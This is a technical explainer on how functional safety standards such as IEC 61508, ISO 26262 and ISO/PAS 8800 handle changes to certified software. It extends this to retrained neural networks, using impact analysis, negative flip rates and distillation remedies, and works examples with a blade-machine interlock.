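# Certifying Learned Components Under Functional Safety Standards When Models Are Retrained

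## Functional safety and what a certificate covers

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly. A sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat is an example. Heat-resistant insulation around the windings protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to detect or respond to anything. Both examples come from the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to IEC 61508, the field's general standard (IEC, 2004).

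Under IEC 61508 and related standards, an assessor accepts a safety-related component based on evidence about one fixed version of it. This works well for relays and tolerably for ordinary software. It is harder for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Developers retrain neural networks, often many times over a product's life, and each new version can behave differently from the old one on any input, so the earlier evidence may no longer hold. How much of it still holds, and who has to check, depends partly on what the certificate covered.

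### One machine and its safety function

The IEC guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which operators lift to clean the blade. The blade is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The hazardous event is an operator reaching the blade while it turns. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so it depends on whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month, and on whether the likely injury is a bruise or an amputation.

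To reduce the risk, the designers add an interlock. When the cover opens by 5 mm or more, a circuit cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, and the blade stops within one second. The interlock performs a safety function, which is a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. The safe state here is a stationary blade and an unpowered motor.

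The hazard analysis determines the 5 mm and one-second values, which define what the function does. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function has to be, and for this machine the guide sets safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Both requirements apply to the whole chain of switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake, so even an excellent switch does not meet them if the brake is worn.

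### Random and systematic failures

A contactor in the interlock can weld shut after years of use, which is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular contactor will fail, and one can fail while others keep working. So engineers can estimate a failure rate from a large population and fit a second contactor in case the first one sticks.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation, and only changing one of these removes it. If someone writes 50 mm instead of 5 mm in the specification, every machine built to it has the fault from the start.

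Software has only systematic failures, because a program does not wear out. The processor that runs it and the memory that stores it can fail at random, but those are hardware failures. A software fault causes the same failure whenever the same triggering inputs and internal state recur. Every copy of the program has the same fault, so running two identical copies side by side gives no protection against it. Software failures can look random in service because the inputs that trigger them arrive irregularly.

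The same is true of learned components. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the cover switch with a camera and a neural network that stops the blade when a hand comes near. If the network misses hands in dark blue gloves, every machine running that version misses them. Repairing the network differs from repairing ordinary software because there is no faulty line of code to find and correct. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a joint report on AI and functional safety whose text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), attributes this difficulty to the use of training data in place of a specification, since the data contains no individual statements against which to check individual behaviours.

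### The SIL bands

IEC 61508 grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level corresponds to a range of values for a failure measure, and the measure used depends on how often the function has to act. For a function that faces less than one demand a year on average (low demand), the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a function that faces one or more demands a year (high demand) or works continuously, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

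| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, which falls in the SIL 2 band and fails on average once in 200 demands. With one demand a year, the hazardous event occurs at a rate of 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years. If operators lift the blade machine's cover every day, its interlock belongs in the right-hand column, where SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The two columns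 meet at one demand a year, and they agree there because a year has 8,760 hours, close to 10⁴, so a PFD of 10⁻² comes to roughly 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour.

These figures provide little information about software because they are calculated mainly from hardware failure rates. IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures by also using the SIL to set how rigorous development must be. For instance, static analysis of error-prone language features has no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4, where a developer who omits it must explain why. The case for a piece of safety software therefore consists largely of records of which methods the developers used on that program and what each check found.

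Developers of learned components have fewer such records and rely more on test results. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a working group of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, judges it unlikely that testing alone can demonstrate the failure rates in the table.

### The family of standards

IEC 61508 is the basic standard, written for any industry. It first appeared in 1998, and the second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for IEC (2026), and the new scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027.

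Manufacturers use IEC 61508 for products they want to sell into several sectors. Most other users work with a sector standard that adapts it:

- IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries. Plant owners and engineering companies use it to assemble safety functions from products that already have a certificate or a documented record of prior use.
- IEC 62061 covers machinery, so it would apply to the blade machine, although the builder could choose an older alternative, ISO 13849.
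- ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It has its own scale of grades, the automotive safety integrity levels A to D.

ISO 21448 also comes from the car industry, but it addresses hazards that arise without any fault. An emergency braking system's camera, processor and software can all work as intended, and the system can still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. The automotive standards call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function is not good enough for the situation. Many errors in learned components fit this description. IEC 61508 has no separate category for them, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses them alongside systematic failures.

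### Who certifies, and what the certificate covers

IEC writes standards but does not issue certificates. According to the foreword to its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), IEC offers no mark of approval and accepts no responsibility for equipment that others declare to conform. Certificates come from independent companies, including exida and the several German firms that share the name TÜV. Their assessors sample the main documents, question the developers, and judge whether the methods suited the SIL and whether the developers followed them.

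A product certificate identifies the product by type and by hardware and software version, often through a separate revision list. It also requires the user to meet conditions, most of which are in the manufacturer's safety manual. Lundteigen describes the manual for ABB's AC 800M, a process-plant controller certified by TÜV SÜD. Engineers may program functions up to SIL 3 in Function Block Diagram or Structured Text, but only up to SIL 2 in Sequential Function Chart. The certificate therefore does not cover a SIL 3 function written as a Sequential Function Chart, even if the program has no errors.

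A product's certificate also does not cover the plant where the product is installed. A certified level sensor, for example, is useless in a tank whose contents it cannot measure. IEC 61511 requires an independent functional safety assessment of the installed system before start-up, and further assessments at intervals during operation.

Field evidence also depends on the version. IEC 61508 lets a manufacturer support some hardware claims with operating experience, and exida suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications as sufficient. Lundteigen calculates that 1,000 devices in service would take 3.4 years to reach that total, and she warns that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the data. Purely as an illustration, if the same target applied to a learned component retrained every three months, 1,000 devices would accumulate about 2.2 million hours on each version,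 about 7 percent of the target, before the next version replaced it.

### What it means to certify to a document

The two documents that most directly address learned components are not full international standards, which limits what anyone can certify against them. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes several kinds of document. An International Standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still under development or on which experts cannot yet agree a standard, and it may become a standard later. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need and lasts at most six years, after which ISO converts or withdraws it. A Technical Report (TR) provides information and sets no requirements.

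ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a Technical Report and contains no requirements, so a component cannot conform to it. An assessor can certify a component to IEC 61508 and use the report's concepts in the reasoning, and a supplier who advertises certification "to TR 5469" can mean little more than that. Lundteigen's chapter calls the document a technical specification, an easy mistake to make. An actual technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, is in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for the project, describes it as a set of requirements for use with the existing functional safety standards.

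ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the counterpart for road vehicles. It does contain a clause of requirements for conformity, so a manufacturer can claim to meet it and an assessor can check the claim. The document dates from December 2024 and cannot stay a PAS beyond 2030, so the claim will eventually go out of date. Conformity also has a looser meaning here than usual. According to the introduction, AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on process or product. Manufacturers instead have to build an argument specific to each project.

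### The assurance argument

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The document that contains it is a safety case. For the blade machine with the camera, the top claim might be that no operator can touch a moving blade. Narrower claims would support it: the network detects a hand at 40 cm, the brake stops the blade before a hand can cover that distance, and the camera reports its own failures. The reasoning explains why these claims together are enough to establish the top claim. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as a measured stopping time or the network's results on several thousand test images.

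Laying out the safety case this way shows which evidence depends on which part. The stopping-time measurements are about the brake, so they remain valid when the network changes, provided the new network does not send its signal later. The test-image results apply only to the network that produced them. After retraining, the claim about hands at 40 cm can stay in the safety case word for word, but it has no supporting evidence until the new network is tested.

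### Why developers retrain, and how online learning differs

A manufacturer could avoid the problem by never changing the network, but the machine's surroundings would still change. ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, the inputs in operation differ from the training data, for example because people wear thicker gloves in winter or a replacement camera renders colours differently. The right answer for any given image stays the same. The inputs can also differ without any change over time, if the developers trained on unrepresentative data.

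In concept drift, the relation between input and correct output changes. If the plant speeds up the blade, so that it takes longer to stop, a hand at 40 cm may now be too close, and the same image would then need a different response. If x is the input and y is the correct output, data drift is a change in P(x) and concept drift is a change in P(y | x). The report's definition of concept drift is looser and includes an accompanying shift in the inputs, but the inputs don't change in its own example of an operator's safe distance from a machine that has become faster.

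Developers also retrain when they find a fault in the field, such as the missed blue gloves, and when customers want new functions, such as detecting tools as well as hands. IET's working group expects the consequences of drift to include retesting, renewed verification and validation, and an updated safety case. ISO/IEC TR 5469 advises developers to plan their update procedures from the earliest stages of design.

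Retraining here means producing new parameters offline and releasing them as a new version. Online learning changes a model's parameters during operation. Collecting data from machines in service is not online learning as long as the running model stays the same. IET points out that conventional functional safety standards require an impact assessment and new verification and validation after any change, before the system returns to operation. Online learning leaves no time for these steps, so ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts it only for AI that cannot affect the safety function.

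The distinction does not depend on how often the network is retrained. A pipeline that retrains it every night and releases the result under a new version number still counts as retraining, and an assessor has, in principle, a fixed version to examine each morning.

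## How IEC 61508 controls a change to ordinary software

When programmable controllers began to replace relays in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that the controllers belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen recounts one objection, which was that software is easier to change than wiring and each change might introduce a new fault. IEC 61508 addresses this concern mainly through a procedure for making changes.

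Even a one-character bug fix to software counts as a modification and falls under clause 7.8 of Part 3, the software part of the standard. In the 1997 draft of Part 3, IEC (1997) notes that software "is not capable of being maintained; it is always modified". By contrast, replacing a worn contactor with an identical one counts as maintenance because it restores the machine to its certified condition. Part 1 has a broader clause, 7.16, for changes to the safety system as a whole, which IEC (1997) titles "Overall modification and retrofit".

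### From request to records

The developer needs a written modification procedure before changing anything. Each change starts with a request that states the change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. The draft's examples of reasons include a systematic fault found in service, new safety legislation, a change to the machine or its use, and a routine audit. Someone with authority must approve the request before work begins. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, covers the same steps for the current edition. It also tells assessors to check for an approval process after the impact analysis, so a developer may need approval to investigate a change and again before making it.

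Impact analysis identifies which parts of a system and which pieces of evidence a proposed change affects. The definition in IEC 61508-4 also covers effects on other systems. For software, the analysis must determine whether the change requires a new hazard and risk analysis, and which development phases the team must repeat. A new hazard analysis can be disruptive because it may show that the function needs a different SIL.

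The standard gives little guidance on how to do an impact analysis. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues note that IEC has published separate standards for fault trees, hazard studies and several other methods, but none for impact analysis. They see some benefit in this, because the developer and assessor can agree on what each case needs, but they say it leaves newcomers "totally in the dark". They also report that inadequate impact analyses have kept products off the market for months and even years.

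If the change affects functional safety, the developers return to "an appropriate phase" of the software lifecycle, in effect the earliest phase that the change affects, and repeat every later phase. For example, they return to coding to fix a typing mistake in the code. If a number in the safety requirements is wrong, they return to the requirements specification and then redo design, coding and testing.

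The developers then write a plan for the modification, which names the staff and the competence they need, specifies the change in detail, and sets out the verification and validation, including how much of each to repeat. Verification compares the output of a phase with its inputs, for example a module with its design, and validation compares the finished software with its safety requirements. The developers have to follow the plan. Afterwards they keep the request, the impact analysis and the decisions based on it, the version history, a list of the documents affected, and the results of the repeated checks. How closely an assessor examines this work depends on the SIL and on what the impact analysis found.

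### The techniques in Table A.8

Table A.8 of Part 3 lists the techniques for modification and grades each one by SIL. HR means highly recommended, R means recommended, and a dash means no recommendation for or against. The entries below come from the 2010 edition, as reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which interprets them for learned components. The grades come from the 1997 draft, which had only six of the entries, and IEC may have revised them since.

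| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Impact analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| 2. Reverify the changed module | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| 3. Reverify affected modules | R | HR | HR | HR |
| 4a. Revalidate the complete system | – | R | HR | HR |
| 4b. Regression validation | not in draft | not in draft | not in draft | not in draft |
| 5. Software configuration management | HR | HR | HR | HR |
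| 6. Data recording and analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| 7. Forward traceability, from safety requirements to modification plan | not in draft | not in draft | not in draft | not in draft |
| 8. Backward traceability, from modification plan to safety requirements | not in draft | not in draft | not in draft | not in draft |

Entries 4a and 4b share a number because a developer has to satisfy only one of them. Regression validation means repeating earlier checks after a change to confirm that the results are still acceptable, and it can cover much less than the complete system. Under the 1997 draft, a SIL 3 developer who did not want to revalidate everything had to justify the omission to the assessor, whereas the 2010 edition lets the developer choose regression validation instead. The assessors' guide is less clear, since it lists complete revalidation and regression testing without marking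 them as alternatives. A developer who plans to do only regression validation would be wise to agree this with the assessor first.

Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, leaves the extent of reverification to judgement. Under IEC (2000), an impact analysis can lead to reverifying only the changed module, every affected module, or the complete system. The choice depends on how many modules the change affects, how critical they are, and the type of change. At SIL 3, assessors following the assessors' guide look for measurable targets in the repeated checks, such as test coverage.

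Configuration management records which versions of the code, documents and tools belong together. Without it, nobody could tell which version of the program an old test result applies to. The 61508 Association's assessment checklist (2023) includes source code, requirements, test plans and results, and the tools used to build and test the program. The developer must be able to rebuild earlier versions, and must keep master copies for as long as the released software is in operation.

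### Changing one constant

Suppose the blade machine has a programmable safety controller and a cleaning mode. With the cover open, the operator holds down a button and the blade turns slowly. If it exceeds 30 revolutions per minute (rpm), the program cuts the power and applies the brake. After a near miss, the manufacturer repeats the hazard analysis and lowers the limit to 20 rpm. The function stays at SIL 2, and the limit is a single constant in the code.

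The request states the hazard (a hand touching the slowly turning blade), the change (30 to 20) and the reason (a revised safety requirement). The manufacturer has already redone the hazard analysis, so the impact analysis mainly has to identify the earliest phase to repeat. That is the software safety requirements specification, because it contains the number 30. If the developers changed only the code, it would no longer match the specification, and a later developer might change it back to 30 to match.

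Going through the program module by module gives the following:

| Module | Effect of the change | Test evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit check | Contains the constant | Developers replace the tests at 29, 30 and 31 rpm with tests at 19, 20 and 21 |
| Start-up self-test | Simulates 25 rpm and expects no trip, so it would now report a fault | Developers lower the simulated speed to 15 rpm and repeat the module's tests |
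| Stop logic | Receives the same trip signal, but at a lower speed | Module results stand; developers repeat the overspeed tests on the machine |
| Speed measurement | None, and earlier tests covered 5 to 60 rpm | Results stand |
| Cover check | None | Results stand |

A hurried analysis would miss the self-test, because its 25 rpm is a separate number in a separate file and a search for the constant's name does not find it. A developer who follows the traceability links from the requirement will find it, provided that someone recorded the link. Missing it would be harmless in this case, because the machine would refuse to start. If the duplicated number had been in the limit check of a second operating mode, the machine would have started normally with the old limit still in force.

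The change also affects the ordinary motor control, which is outside the safety program and runs the blade at 25 rpm during cleaning. Unless someone lowers that speed too, the safety function will stop the blade at every cleaning, and operators will start looking for ways to bypass it.

Suppose the original validation used 200 tests. The developers choose regression validation and run 14 tests on the two changed modules, 6 overspeed tests on the machine, and 20 more that sample the functions they believe are unaffected. They keep the other 160 results on file. In the safety case, they must reword the claim about cleaning speed and support it with new results. They leave the claim that the blade stops within one second of the cover opening unchanged, along with its test results and brake measurements. Developers traditionally make these judgements by hand, as *An Approach to Maintaining Safety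 Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) observes.

The manufacturer's plan must also cover every site that runs the program, and customers who install the update must do their own analysis. Rockwell Automation's *Validate the Project*, a safety controller manual, states that IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before users upgrade or modify components in a certified system. It adds that a validation test holds only for the application tested, so a plant that moves the program to another installation must validate it again with the new sensors, wiring and actuators.

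### ISO 26262 and calibration data

ISO 26262, the automotive standard, distinguishes a change from a modification, while IEC 61508 treats them together. In the definitions that Myklebust and colleagues quote from the first edition of ISO 26262, a change happens during the lifecycle of one item (a system that provides some function of the vehicle), and a modification creates a new item from an existing one. For example, fixing a fault in a brake controller is a change, but adapting that controller for a different car is a modification. The manufacturer then uses an impact analysis to decide which parts of the lifecycle to repeat for the new car.

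Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a change management clause much like the IEC procedure. Someone submits a written request with a reason, the team analyses the impact, and authorised people accept, reject or postpone the change. The team then records what it did.

Part 6 of ISO 26262 has an annex on software whose behaviour depends on separately supplied data, a subject that IEC 61508 develops less fully. Configuration data control how developers build the program, for example by including or leaving out a feature. Calibration data are values that engineers supply after the build, such as an engine's idle speed, so a manufacturer can use the same program in several cars with different values. A wrong value can be as dangerous as wrong code, so engineers have to specify the valid values and units of safety-related calibration data, record which values depend on each other, verify the data, and guard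 against unintended changes.

IEC 61508 has similar but more general rules. The 61508 Association's checklist requires developers to express configuration data as permitted ranges and authorised combinations of values. They must also protect operating parameters against out-of-range values, unauthorised changes and corruption. The 1997 draft adds checks that the data are complete, have correct values and suit the software that reads them.

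The speed limit in the example could have been a parameter of this kind. Suppose the manufacturer had stored it separately, validated the program for every limit from 10 to 40 rpm, and written the self-test to take its simulated speeds from the stored value. Lowering the limit from 30 to 20 rpm would then stay within the validated range. Someone would still have to justify the new value and check that each machine had loaded it correctly, but the program and nearly all of its evidence would not change.

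Calibration data are the closest thing in the older standards to the weights of a neural network, since in both cases a fixed program reads numbers that determine what it does. But an engineer can say what a calibration value such as idle speed is for and which settings are sensible, whereas no permitted range for a single weight would show whether the network still detects a hand in a blue glove.

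### Traceable and local effects

In the blade machine example, the developers skipped 160 tests because they believed the speed limit does not affect the cover check. Skipping them is sound only if the developers can trace the effects of a change and those effects stay within modules they have identified. If any module might affect any other, the only safe outcome of any impact analysis is to reverify the complete system.

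This belief has some support for ordinary software, because developers following IEC 61508 design programs to make it hold. Under the rules for modular programs described in Part 7, each module has one well-defined task, connections between modules are few and documented, and developers must justify each use of a variable that several modules share. Part 7 also recommends hiding a module's data behind a small set of access procedures. It gives the example of a directory of names with procedures to insert, delete and find an entry. A developer can completely change how the names are stored, and the rest of the program will behave as before as long as those three procedures do.

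These rules make it likely, but not certain, that a change will have only local effects. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software validation, reproduced on a quality-management forum in Elsmar's *Software Validation After a Change*, warns that a seemingly small local change may significantly affect the whole system. NASA's software handbook also warns that changes can have unintended consequences in unrelated parts of a system. Regression tests on supposedly unaffected functions, like the 20 in the example, are meant to catch these effects.

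It is harder to establish how well engineers trace effects in practice. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) draws on interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India who work on an industrial control system certified to SIL 2, with more than a million lines of code. Before committing a change, developers complete a 12-question form covering details including the modified files and their SILs, the documents to update and the tests to run. Estimates for an average analysis ranged from five minutes to two days, and the total came to roughly 50 to 100 hours per engineer per year. That is little time for a program of that size, and the company would be unlikely to repeat its full validation for every bug fix.

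The interviews also give some reason for doubt. The engineers seemed to have more trouble with effects on requirements, documents and tests than with effects on source code, and one senior developer described indirectly affected tests as "quite difficult" to find. Another engineer, who had no way to check whether the answers on the form were true, said, "I am the judge." The sample is small and comes from a single company, but other sources describe similar trouble. According to *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021), safety engineers trace by hand between a design and its safety analyses, so they have to go through all the fault trees and failure tables again after each design change. Recorded links help, but UL Solutions' *Automotive Spice Pocket Guide* (2024), a handbook on assessing automotive development processes, cautions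 that their existence does not show that the linked information is consistent.

The assumption sometimes fails even for ordinary software. When it does, developers can usually find the link they missed afterwards, such as a shared variable or a number copied into a second file. They can then repair the fault, record the link, and do a better impact analysis next time. Retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters at once, and it leaves no comparable link to find.

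## What changes inside a model when it is retrained

A neural network uses the same weights for every input, whereas the program in the blade machine could keep its speed limit in one module and its cover check in another. A network that looks for hands uses the same weights for images of bare hands, gloves and empty tables. When training adjusts those weights to correct the results for one kind of image, the results for other images change too.

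Suppose the manufacturer has already trained a toy model with two weights to recognise hands in dark gloves, and customers now complain that shadows stop the blade. The model multiplies an image's darkness by one weight (0.7) and its finger-like edges by the other (2), adds the results, and stops the blade if the score reaches 1. A training step on a shadow image lowers each weight by half the image's value for that feature. If the image has a darkness of 1 and an edge value of 0.2, the weights become 0.2 and 1.9.

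| Image | Darkness | Edges | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10, needless stop | 0.58, correct |
| Hand in dark glove | 1 | 0.4 | 1.50, correct | 0.96, missed |
| Bare hand | 0 | 0.8 | 1.60, correct | 1.52, correct |

If a is the list of feature values for the shadow and x is the list for any other image, that image's score falls by 0.5 × (x · a). The gloved hand is dark like the shadow, so its score falls by 0.54, while the bare hand's score falls by only 0.08. For a small training step, a deep network follows roughly the same rule, with the gradient of the score with respect to the weights in place of the features. Engineers can compute the dot product of these gradients only for images they have collected.

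Developers usually retrain on old and new data together, so any examples of gloved hands in the training set move the weights back toward values that work for gloved hands. The size of this effect depends on how many such examples there are and on the other data the weights have to fit.

Clause 9.2.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, contrasts learned components with ordinary software, in which engineers can verify each risk mitigation separately. In a learned component, a mitigation may consist of extra training data, whose influence on the finished model is uncertain, and data added for one risk also affects the measures against others. Engineers doing an impact analysis therefore have no list of unaffected modules to work from. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) adds that dependency analysis cannot guarantee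 that a test is safe to skip after an update to learned weights.

The effect can be large. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two driving planners, which are networks that choose a car's path, on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one group at a time. In one run, training on the last group, labelled "stationary", increased one planner's average path error on the other six groups by 8.22 metres. When the same group came earlier, training on it did similar damage, but the next update largely reversed it. The training method may be partly responsible, because the experiment left out a form of weight averaging that the planner's published version uses.

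### Same data, different model

Retraining can produce a different model even without new data. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, and many sets of weights fit the data about equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions.

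The main vision experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs with only the random seed changed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely correlated with accuracy on the corrupted images, so picking the copy with the best test score would not reliably have found the one that handled corruption best.

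D'Amour and colleagues saw a similar pattern in medical imaging. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than sampling noise readily explains, although this analysis was exploratory. Similarly, two versions of the blade machine's model could have the same test score, but only one might work with a replacement camera.

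In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a more dramatic effect when they retrained the perception part of a simulated car from a new random start and left the part that makes driving decisions unchanged. On its own, the new perception model was almost as good as the old one. Its maps of the road scored 0.586 for overlap with the truth, against 0.593 for the old model. But when the new model was connected to the old decision part, the car completed 53.87 percent of the route on average, down from 100 percent, and a driving score that also penalises collisions fell from 98.58 to 34.91. The test used a single scenario, a right turn into dense traffic.

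The decision part takes the perception model's internal numbers as input, and retraining changed what those numbers represented. This interface was learned, unlike the documented connections between modules in an IEC 61508 program, so reverifying only the changed module would have missed the failure. A linear conversion between the old and new numbers restored the driving score to 96.00.

### Counting negative flips

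A negative flip is an input that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test inputs that flip in this way:

NFR = (number of inputs where the old model is right and the new one wrong) / (number of test inputs)

Suppose the blade machine's developers have 10,000 test images. The old network is right on 9,500 of them. The new one gets 120 of those wrong, but is right on 180 of the 500 that the old one got wrong.

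| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 9,380 | 120 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Total | 9,560 | 440 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 95.0 to 95.6 percent, but the new model gets 120 images wrong that the old model got right. The NFR is 1.2 percent. Some papers use a different denominator. For instance, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right, which here gives 1.26 percent.

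Yan and colleagues also compare the NFR with the rate expected if the two models made errors independently. That rate is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate, or 0.95 × 0.044 = 4.18 percent. The example's NFR is about 29 percent of that figure, so the new model has kept much of the old one's behaviour.

The effect on safety depends on where the 120 failures fall. Suppose 300 of the test images show hands in dark gloves, and the old network detected 285 of them, or 95 percent. If all 120 flips are in this group and none of the gains are, the new network detects 165, or 55 percent, while its accuracy on the other 9,700 images rises from 95.0 to 96.9 percent. For an operator who wears dark gloves all day, the detection rate is 55 percent. If each image stood for one demand on the safety function, the miss rate for this operator would rise from 5 percent, which is in the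 SIL 1 band for low demand, to 45 percent, which is outside every band.

Failures do cluster like this in service. The robotaxi company Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The report describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then moved off before it had finished signalling. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* says the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. The defect may be unrelated to retraining, but stops for school buses make up a tiny share of driving, so failures at them would barely change an average over all driving.

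### How often updated models regress

In the older experiments by Yan and colleagues, every update produced negative flips. Two copies of the small classifier ResNet-18, trained on the same photographs from different random starts, had nearly equal error rates of about 30 percent, but the NFR between them was 6.44 percent. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with a modern one still caused negative flips on about 3 percent of the images.

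Newer measurements are similar. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) compares an old ResNet-18 trained on half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories with a new one trained on all of them. On the original categories, 9.15 percent of test images flipped from right to wrong. When the new network was larger, the error rate on those categories fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent, but 6.14 percent of the images still flipped. The paper also tests a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, with only its final layer retrained. The negative flip rate (NFR) was 7.08 percent, so freezing most of a model does not confine the effects to a few inputs.

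*ContinualDrive* compared each updated driving planner with the version it would replace, using 56 simulated 20-second scenarios. To pass, a planner had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make some progress. The weaker planner, PlanTF, passed 32 scenarios before the updates. After full retraining on all seven groups, it failed 19 of those and passed 4 new ones. The stronger planner, Diffusion Planner, passed 48 before the updates, then failed 14 of those and passed 3 new ones. Both are research planners, and PlanTF had plenty of room to improve.

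Averages hid much of this change. In the main runs, a single PlanTF update changed the result on 26 to 29 percent of the scenarios outside the group it trained on, but moved the overall pass rate by at most 6 percentage points. Some of the changed results are due to randomness, since two runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A safety case can lose its evidence for a given scenario whether or not the change is random.

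### Training methods that reduce flips

The most common remedy is distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which puts extra weight on examples that the old model got right. Its loss function is

L = (ordinary classification loss) + λ × Σ [α + β × c(x)] × D(x)

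where c(x) is 1 if the old model was right on x and 0 otherwise, D(x) is the distance between the two models' outputs, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The best setting they found was α = 1 and β = 5. Imitating the old model only where it was right (α = 0) worked worse than ordinary distillation.

Ensembles average the outputs of several networks. This partly cancels the random differences between training runs, so the predictions of two ensembles differ less than those of two single networks. The results below are for ResNet-18 trained twice on ImageNet.

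| Method | New model's error rate | NFR | Parameters in operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation reduces accuracy slightly. Ensembles need about sixteen times as much computing in operation, which can make it hard for a controller to meet its deadlines. The old model must also be an ensemble, so a manufacturer with a single certified network in the field cannot achieve the figure in the last row.

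Ricci and colleagues' method discourages new categories from crowding out old ones during training, and distils from both the old model and a freshly trained one. It needs one extra training run, and developers must tune its strength for each dataset. In their ImageNet test, it cut the NFR from 9.15 to 6.09 percent with almost no change in overall error. An alternative that distils eight new networks and the old one into a single network reached 7.61 percent.

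Another approach constrains the flip rate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises work by Xie and colleagues, who required an NFR of zero or below a set limit, then relaxed this requirement into a distillation penalty to make training practical. With the penalty, training aims for the limit but does not guarantee it. The paper also covers methods that run the old model alongside the new one and choose between their answers, so both models must be maintained. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), Schumann and colleagues instead blend the old and new weights.

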